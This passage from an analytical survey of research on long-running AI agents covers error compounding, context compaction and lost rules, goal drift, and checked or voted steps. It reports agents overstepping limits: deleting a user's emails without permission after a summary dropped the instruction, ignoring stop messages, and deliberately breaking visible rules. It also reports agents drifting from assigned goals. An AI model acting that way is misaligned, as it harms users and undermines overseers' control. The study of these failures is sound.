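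| Condition | What the model receives | Slope | Fall in the odds of success when the operations double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 36% |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −0.69 | 50% |
| Padded | All the operations in one turn | −0.40 | 33% |

The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds of success, so the last column is $1-e^{\text{slope}}$. Success fell faster with the compressed history than with the full one, the opposite of what we would expect if length caused the decline. In the padded condition, success started lower but fell at about the same rate as in the natural one. Mittal concludes that the many dependent steps cause the decline, and warns companies against cutting an agent's history to save money.

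The warning is reasonable, but the conclusion goes too far. The compressed condition shortened the context but also removed the model's own earlier working, and losing that working could easily explain the steeper decline. In *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), when GPT-5.2 had to produce several moves of a checkers puzzle in one response, the later moves were much more reliable if the first was correct. Deleting history can therefore help when the history contains mistakes, but it can hurt when the working is good.

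The padded condition can't settle the question either, because it keeps both the number of operations and most of the text. Contexts with at most 32 short operations are also a poor test of long contexts.

Mittal's fourth task, in which the model must follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link, is closer to an agent's work. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 67% of the time with 8 and 27% with 16. No model did better than 33% with 16 links. Each score seems to come from about 15 runs, and the models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are small or old. Agents in late 2026 often complete far longer runs, so a sharp decline within 16 steps isn't true of agents in general.

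The study also reports that accuracy on single steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This contradicts the constant reliability that Mittal's formula $r^H$ assumes. The scoring method affects what we can infer about the cause. If each step must match the true state, one early error makes all later balances wrong, and accuracy falls even if the model adds as well as before.

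The projection to longer tasks has a clearer problem. Mittal reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100 steps. But $0.61^8$ is about 2%, and $0.61^{100}$ is practically zero. The projections make sense only as averages over very different cases. For example, suppose reliability is 0.995 in 40% of cases and 0.35 in the rest. The mean is 0.61, and average success is

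$$0.4 \times 0.995^{H} + 0.6 \times 0.35^{H}$$

which gives 38% at 8 steps and 24% at 100, close to Mittal's figures. In this mixture, one group of agents does fairly well at 100 steps and the other has almost no chance at 8, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent.

### The same steps in a longer task

A cleaner test gives a model the same opening steps in a short task and a long one. Zhao (2026) did this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* with chains of small calculations, where each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. The prompt lists all the numbers in advance. The short task had 24 steps, and the long one had the same 24 followed by 24 more. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

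Earlier mistakes can't explain this difference, because a run counted as correct only if it contained no mistake up to that point. The extra steps in longer tasks can't explain it either by giving more chances for error, since the comparison stops at step 24. Task length must have made the opening steps harder in some way.

In a later experiment, Zhao tested the effects of prompt length and step count separately. Doubling the lists in the prompt while still asking for 24 results lowered the success rate by 11.5 percentage points. Keeping the longer lists and asking for 48 results lowered it by only another 1.3 points. For gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the total drop was larger, at 31.5 points, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it.

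Length alone is unlikely to explain this result, because the longer lists added only 144 tokens. The context rot seen with unrelated filler could hardly be so strong over so few tokens. The added numbers look just like the ones the model has to use, so their effect is probably closer to that of Chroma's near-misses.

Agents show a similar pattern, though the tasks were less controlled. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on short tasks ended before the first subtask was complete, compared with 25% on very long tasks. The paper interprets this as a sign that one error leads to another, but errors that build up over many subtasks can't explain a failure in the first, so the longer tasks must have been harder from the start.

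Two other findings differ on how much length matters. *ProgramDistill* (2026) grades software tasks by depth, from 1 to 8. From the shallowest tasks to the deepest, the average success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the typical prompt grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500. Most of that growth came by depth 4, but success kept falling afterwards, and deeper tasks were harder even among runs with similar prompt lengths. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a study of web agents in which success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer interaction history. The task was the same, so the added history must have caused the drop, through its length or its content.

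### Where agents break and whether they recover

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled stages by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. It measures a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, so an agent's repeated failed actions don't add to the length. More than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models covered websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

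In each area, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on website tasks and later on operating system and database tasks, while robot tasks got worse with almost any extension. The number of steps at which success drops therefore differs by area. Because every extension adds steps, text and new decisions together, HORIZON shows where success falls more clearly than why. An AI judge assigned most of the causes of failure, and it often chose poor division of the task into subtasks.

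Recovery matters here because a mistake ruins a run only if nothing repairs it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and biology. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake at all. The chance that a step was wrong depended heavily on the step before:

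| | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures don't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a hard stretch of a task would also produce several errors in a row, even if none affected the others. The planted errors in the arithmetic test are better evidence of cause, but that task is much simpler.

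Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend on feedback. In software engineering, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of those tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. In terminal use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Terminal runs make up almost three quarters of the collection, so the overall recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects those runs. *ASIWorld* (2026) found a similar contrast in a survival game, where most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but neglected preparations when there was no error message.

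The law firm's reconciliation failed because the agent didn't open an addendum, a mistake that triggers no error message. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested such cases by having six models continue from their own failed runs without a hint. The models noticed that something was wrong in only 19.8% to 37.7% of cases, after an average delay of 9 to 42 steps, depending on the model.

The information needed to notice an earlier mistake is often already in the context. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often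 agents do act on such evidence.

Recovering from only some errors may not be enough to complete a task. Among 727 runs with errors in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Part of the difference is probably because both recovery and success are more likely on easier tasks.

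Some errors also recur no matter how often a model tries. In their checkers puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé used a separate model call for each move and gave it only the current position, which removed both the long history and the past mistakes. Most moves had almost no errors, but on the larger boards o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. A single wrong move then ruined the run because later calls had no record they could use to detect it.

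### A hazard that rises within runs and falls across tasks

If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the risk of failure should rise as a run goes on. The Weibull fits to METR's data seem to show the opposite, a hazard that falls with task length. Both can be true, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task is rising, not just constant as in the earlier example. Here, half the tasks are again easy and half hard, and the invented figures give the chance of failing at each step:

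| Step | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All runs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 1% | 60% | 21% |
| 3 | 2% | 70% | 13% |
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 8% |

Zhao proves more generally that a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ across tasks is compatible with any shape $k \geq \kappa$ within individual tasks, including values above 1, which mean a rising hazard.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Suppose a task of length $t$ has difficulty $Z$, and an agent completes it with probability $p = e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the time scale. The chance that four independent runs all succeed is

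$$p^4 = e^{-4Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(4^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}$$

So four successes in a row at length $t$ are as likely as one success at length $4^{1/k}\,t$, and the 50% horizon for four successes should be shorter than the ordinary one by a factor of $4^{1/k}$. That factor is 4 if the hazard is constant and about 10 if $k=0.6$. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6 and a rising hazard.

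This estimate assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, which was false for two models on the chains of sums. If the assumption is also false for METR's tasks, some of the apparent rise within runs comes from longer tasks being harder from the start.

Zhao also measured the hazard within single runs, without that assumption. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower. For gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding shortfall at 96 steps was 13 points. At least on this task, an agent halfway through a run was at greater risk of failing than one at the start. This weakens the argument that replacing it with a fresh agent would raise the risk of failure.

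## How agents lose instructions and goals during long runs

An agent can also fail by breaking a rule or pursuing the wrong goal, even when it does the work well. Suppose a partner at the law firm had told the agent to look for misplaced costs but not to post corrections without approval. An agent that found the $23,500 and immediately posted the right correction would have done the bookkeeping well but disobeyed the partner.

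An agent might disobey a rule because its harness deleted the rule from the context to save space, which is the explanation with the strongest evidence. The rule might also still be in the context but influence the agent less as other text accumulates, or the agent might have drifted towards a different goal.

### How a harness summarizes a run

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied it in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents, where it works as follows:

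1. After each reply from the model, the harness compares the number of tokens used with a threshold. Most harnesses set this at 90–95% of the context window.
2. Once a run reaches the threshold, the harness asks the model to summarize its work so far.
3. The harness starts a fresh context with its standing instructions (the system prompt), the summary and a request to continue.
4. When that context fills up too, the model writes a new summary based on the old one and everything since.

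When an agent's conversation is summarized, rules in the system prompt stay in place automatically, but a rule the user gave in conversation is kept only if the summary repeats it.

A summary could easily leave out the partner's rule. When the context fills up, the agent has read the ledger and found some suspicious bills, but it isn't ready to post anything, so the rule hasn't come up. A summary that lists the bills and the cases still to check would look complete without it. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, point out that people naturally describe progress as what is done and what remains, while many rules describe what must not happen. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules even though it needs them to do so correctly. In their tests, models dropped constraints even though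 the summarization prompt explicitly asked for those that should persist.

Compaction can also make agents lose track of what they have done. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from training a model to work in a command-line terminal. The requested summary length didn't fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

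When summaries work properly, strong models seem to lose little progress. Salle and colleagues varied the summarization threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at the lowest threshold when reproducing research papers, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60. In all these tasks, the agent's work was saved in files that it could reread after a summary, but it couldn't reread a rule that had appeared only in the conversation.

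### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described the best-known case in a February 2026 post. Yue had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent and called the episode a "rookie mistake".

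Reports differ on how much damage the agent did. Fortune says it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says it reportedly tried to delete emails. Both rely on Yue's account of the cause. Compaction is a plausible explanation for why the deletions began, but not for why they continued, since after they started Yue sent three messages telling the agent to stop.

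In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on Yue's account. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox with instructions not to act until told. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary no longer contained the instruction.

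Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because a summary can distort the task as well as omit the rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary changed the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

### How often rules survive a summary

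Estimates of how many rules survive range from less than a fifth to about four fifths. At the low end, Wang and colleagues inserted one of 15 constraints into long histories of chats, tool use or web research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints. Several features of the history and the constraint made a difference:

- In tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%, but it fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000.
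- Summaries usually kept a constraint more often if it appeared near the end.
- Prefacing the constraint with a statement that it was important raised retention from 24% to 38% for gpt-oss with one of the two summarization prompts.
- Constraints on how to reach an answer, such as a required check, survived least often.

Some of the loss may come from how Wang and colleagues built the histories. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as expired. This can't be the whole explanation, because retention was also low in the web research histories, which were single continuous runs. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

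Salle and colleagues found much higher retention in 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. Of the 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, the next summary kept 81%. The rest were not a random sample:

| Type of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The higher overall figure may reflect better summarizers and more coherent sessions. Feature requests, which survive well, were also the largest category. For safety, the last row matters more than the average, because it shows that a single compaction loses more than a third of prohibitions.

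A long run may go through many compactions, and the losses can add up. If each summary kept 90% of the rules and nothing restored the lost ones, about 35% would survive ten summaries. Salle and colleagues saw such a decline in a task where agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or wrap existing code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93.

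This probably overstates how fast any one model loses rules. The average summary omitted 0.51 rules for Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models also compacted most often, so some of the apparent decline may come from their larger share of the later summaries. The mix of easy and hard tasks discussed earlier has a similar effect on averages.

### What agents do once a rule is gone

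An agent that has lost a rule doesn't necessarily break it. Three experiments compare agents that still had the rule with agents that had lost it:

| Experiment | Full history | Summary with the rule | Summary without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 0% | 8% | 37% |
| Chen, workplace rules | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Ying and colleagues, system operations | 0% | 0% | 87% |

The second row comes from *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), which gave agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that conflicted with it. Across seven models, violations rose from 0% with the full history to 30% after compaction. Agents that had never received the rule did what it forbade 47% of the time, so losing the rule had roughly the same effect as never receiving it.

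Ying and colleagues' rate is higher for several reasons. They put agents under time pressure and made a forbidden action, such as rolling back a production system without its owner's approval, available at a critical moment. The researchers also deleted the rules from the summaries themselves, rather than relying on the summaries to omit them, and used four situations in which violations were common. Across all ten situations in that part of the study, agents without the rules broke them in 62% of runs. The experiment therefore shows how much a missing rule can matter, but not how often real summaries omit one.

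Chen also varied where the rule came from. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserves. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was a stored memory and by 33 when it came from a tool's output.

The type of rule also mattered. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, but by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing passwords or personal data. Models learn many general norms in training and don't depend on the context for them, but they can't know from training that this firm wants a partner to approve every correction.

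The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke organizational rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If a company tests a model that reliably follows rules and then has a cheaper one write the summaries, the tested model could break rules much more often without the company noticing.

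A direct fix is to keep rules out of the summary and copy them unchanged into each new context. Chen found no violations with this method in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect constraints from the user's messages and add them after the summary. This raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96% on multiple-choice questions about what to do next. However, the small model reads only those messages, so it would miss a rule inside a document, like the law firm's addendum on cost advances.

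### Rules that are still in the context

Attention dilution can be expected to weaken a rule even if nobody deletes it, because each added token takes a little attention weight away from it. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which agents obeyed prohibitions less as conversations got longer. Gamage attributes the decline to dilution.

Other experiments found little fading. In all 100 sessions of Wang and colleagues' inbox test, the agent obeyed the instruction while it remained in the context, which was up to 100,000 tokens long. GLM-5.1 never broke Chen's rules in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. Little in these tests competed with the rules, so they don't show that a rule can stay effective indefinitely.

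Agents can also break a visible rule for reasons unrelated to length. In one part of Ying and colleagues' study, agents that could see the rules and had a chance to break them did so in 28 of 300 runs (9.33%). The published totals imply that all 28 came from one of the six situations, which had 50 runs. Agents in that situation had to recover a missing research file and were not allowed to reach an external service. Fading should affect all six situations to some extent, so a better explanation is that this task made breaking the rule unusually attractive, and that agents did so deliberately rather than because they forgot it.

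### When the goal itself shifts

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it by having a model manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, two goals that by design required different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch.

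The main drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in the right stocks falls below the share in a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2. All four models drifted. When the prompt simply stated a profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. A prompt that called profit the only goal greatly reduced drift.

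In a harder version, the model's instructions were to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to its main goal of cutting emissions, and then return to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after switching back in all 240 runs, even when it had spent 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Models failed to sell the old stocks more often than they failed to buy the right new ones.

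To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the temporary phase with one word repeated to the same length. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the drift. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies, as if the model were continuing the pattern. This resembles the self-conditioning in the arithmetic experiments, where models that saw their own errors made more mistakes. The evidence is only suggestive, because most correlations between the two kinds of drift were not statistically significant.

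Newer models resist the same pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models from 2025. Apart from GPT-4o mini, none drifted over 30 quarters beyond minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues scored the portfolio at each step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{right stocks} - \text{wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

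If the agent invests the whole budget, this equals the share held in the wrong stocks.

Many of these models did drift when they inherited another model's history. After GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, another model took over the portfolio with the full record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. When the inherited history contained a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time.

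Some of this drift may be unfinished work rather than a change of goal. In the 32-quarter test, models typically put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but an agent that knows its goal and forgets to sell seems different from one that has adopted a new goal. GPT-5-mini did much better once the prompt stated that existing holdings counted.

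The effect also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a hospital queue, despite pressure to put the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and a new agent can reorder it in one step. The simulations show that giving a new agent the full record can also pass on its predecessor's drift. Neither included the strongest models of late 2026, so the results don't establish whether those models still inherit drift.

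### Random failures and directed ones

An agent that fails differently each time poses a different danger from one that persistently pursues the wrong goal. Comparing several runs can expose random errors, but not an error the agent makes every time, because every run will contain it. When an agent keeps repeating the same error, its actions may also add up to something nobody wanted.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which kind of failure becomes more common as models reason and act for longer. They use the statistical distinction between bias, the consistent part of an error, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. For a numerical answer $\hat{y}$ whose correct value is $y$, the average squared error splits into

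$$E[(\hat{y}-y)^2] = \underbrace{(E[\hat{y}]-y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E[(\hat{y}-E[\hat{y}])^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose the law firm's misplaced costs are $23,500. One agent always reports $20,500, while another reports $20,500 half the time and $26,500 the other half. Both are always wrong by $3,000, but the first agent's incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1. Averaging many runs would remove the second agent's error but not the first's.

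Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent in several experiments, but the effect of model size varied. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. Incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while an agent improves. If squared bias falls from 90 to 10 and variance stays at 10, incoherence rises from 10% to 50% even though total error drops by 80%. Questions that are hard for the model may also cause both the longer reasoning and the inconsistency. Most test questions have a correct answer but offer little to gain by pursuing another goal, so they may be weak evidence about agents that do have something to gain.

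A more basic problem is that inconsistent outcomes don't imply aimless behaviour. For a yes-or-no failure that occurs with probability $p$, such as deleting emails without permission, the average squared error is $p$. Of this, $p^2$ is squared bias and $p(1-p)$ is variance, so incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is $1-p$. By this measure, any rare failure counts as mostly random, even a deliberate betrayal that an agent attempts once in a hundred runs.

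In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, $p$ was 0.3 after compaction, which gives an incoherence of 70%. Yet the deletions were purposeful, and nearly all followed a summary that omitted the instruction. Running the agent several times and comparing the results could have revealed the problem in a simulation, but in a real inbox the first bad run would have deleted the emails before any comparison was possible.

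## Splitting a task into small checked steps

Splitting a task into small steps doesn't by itself make it more likely to succeed. If an engineer gives 100 dependent steps to 100 separate model calls, and each call is 99% reliable with independent errors, all of them go right 37% of the time. The result is the same if one agent does every step at that reliability. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that even when errors aren't independent, a chain of steps is never more reliable than its weakest step. Splitting helps only if it makes individual steps more reliable, for instance by shortening the context, or if it lets the harness check for errors between steps and redo the steps that failed.

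With enough checking, a small model has made more than a million puzzle moves in a row without a mistake, but the method relies on features of the puzzle that most work lacks. A 2026 rewrite of a large program shows that splitting can also work on messier tasks, provided good checks already exist.

### What a check is worth

A check that catches 90% of errors and triggers a correct retry raises the success rate over those 100 steps to about 90%, as calculated earlier. This assumes that the retry always works and that the check never rejects good work. Aksu gives a formula that needs neither assumption. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $\beta$ the chance that the check accepts a correct answer, and $\alpha$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the harness repeats the step until the check accepts an answer, that answer is correct with probability

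$$r = \frac{p\beta}{p\beta + (1-p)\alpha}$$

and the step takes $1/(p\beta + (1-p)\alpha)$ attempts on average. The table applies this to 100 steps with $p = 0.99$ and a check that misses 10% of errors:

| Correct answers wrongly rejected | Attempts per step | Success over 100 steps | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 | 90% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.06 | 90% | 85% |
| 20% | 1.26 | 88% | 96% |
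| 50% | 2.02 | 82% | 98% |

False alarms do little harm when a step is easy to retry. They lower the success rate slightly, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. They do much more harm if a person has to review every alarm. With a 5% false alarm rate, that person would see about six alarms per run, five of them false, and might well start approving everything.

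Equivalently, a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $\beta/\alpha$. This ratio is 10 in the first row, so odds of 99 to 1 become 990 to 1. The same check still leaves a hard step unreliable. If the model gets a step right only 10% of the time, the check raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, or 53%, and the step takes about five attempts. A task with one such step will fail about half the time even if every other step is reliable.

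Retries also work less well in practice than in the formula, which treats each attempt as a fresh start. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests agents on business spreadsheets and tracks tasks in which the agent hit at least one error. On financial models, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of these tasks but passed only 9% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one in 50% and passed 45%. The first figure counts a task even if the agent fixed only one of several errors, so MiniMax probably left others in place. Still, the comparison suggests that a weak model can fix the error it sees and then fail the task anyway.

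### A million moves without an error

The best-known demonstration of small checked steps comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER handles each move as follows:

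1. The harness sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It leaves out all earlier moves.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards the reply if it exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example because a disk is missing from the new position.
4. The harness repeats the call until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

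To see why voting works so well, suppose each vote is correct with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer $k$ ahead, and flip every vote. The flipped sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original has $k$ more correct votes than wrong ones and the flipped version has $k$ more wrong ones, so the original is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the correct answer wins the vote. The chance of getting all $s$ steps right is therefore

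$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and 1,048,575 moves, the required lead makes a dramatic difference:

| Lead $k$ | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that every move is right | Votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

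Increasing the lead from 3 votes to 4 adds a third to the cost and raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. Each extra vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. For a fixed chance of success, the lead must grow in proportion to $\ln s$, and the total cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$.

The method needs very small steps because two votes count as the same only if they match exactly. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves, each with a 99% chance of being correct, only about 1 call in 23,000 would return either the correct sequence or the most likely wrong one. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

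Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves and projected each one's cost. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They estimated that a lead of 3 would give it at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. According to the formula, that requires an error rate below about 0.36% per move. The run took more than three million calls and contained no errors. They calculate that this choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B looked even cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable.

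One perfect run can't confirm a 95% success rate. The voting records are better evidence for the formula because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts.

Discarding suspicious replies mattered mainly because errors clustered on the same moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Some replies for that move misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two versions of this mistake led to different positions, so the wrong votes were split between them, which helped the correct answer win.

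### Where voting stops working

MAKER's prompt contains the entire strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can follow a procedure for a very long time, but doesn't test whether it can find one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's summary of the research, describes the result as executing a known plan and names planning as a next step.

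Meyerson and colleagues began testing whether agents can find the steps themselves, using multiplication problems. Their agents had to propose ways of dividing a problem in two, vote on the proposals, solve the pieces and vote again. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. However, arithmetic is among the easiest tasks to divide.

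Voting also requires answers that can match. A Hanoi move has one correct result, but programmers can write the same function in many ways, so ten correct programs might get one vote each. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting among five attempts added only 2.0 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Running each program against tests avoids this problem, because programs written differently can pass the same tests.

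The most serious limitation is that voting corrects errors only if the correct answer is the most common one. Otherwise, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. For example, if the model is right 40% of the time on a step and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the correct answer has a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is 3 votes and a 2% chance when it is 10.

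This is what happened when Pushkin and Abbé tried MAKER's voting on their checkers puzzle, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. As in MAKER, they supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each move, with a lead of 3. They compared this with single calls and with their own method, LEAD, here using o4-mini:

| Pieces per side | Moves | Single calls | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
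| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

With voting, a model weaker than o4-mini completed a million moves of Tower of Hanoi, but o4-mini usually failed to complete 168 moves of checkers even with voting, because it gets a few of the steps wrong more often than not.

LEAD gives the model slightly more context on those steps. It first collects several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and the harness votes on the move where these longer answers overlap. The model often gets a move right as part of a longer sequence even when it gets that move wrong in isolation. LEAD uses about 5.6 million tokens per 12-piece puzzle, compared with 1.3 million for plain voting. It also misses an error that all the first answers share. On the largest boards,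 GPT-5.2's answers agreed on wrong moves so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial answers to 70.

A simple program that counts the pieces might have done better than any of these votes. On the two hardest moves that Pushkin and Abbé examined, o4-mini mostly failed by dropping one piece from a long row of identical ones, which left the board too short. A count would reveal this mistake every time, however many answers contained it. MAKER's format check similarly rejects positions with a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé didn't try a count because they ruled out external tools to test the models' own abilities. They suggest that numbering the pieces could also help, which fits the finding that models copied and transformed records more accurately when the records had labels.

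*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction in theoretical terms and classifies MAKER's voting as redundancy rather than a deterministic check. Voting compares the model's answers only with one another, not with a known fact as a count of the pieces does.

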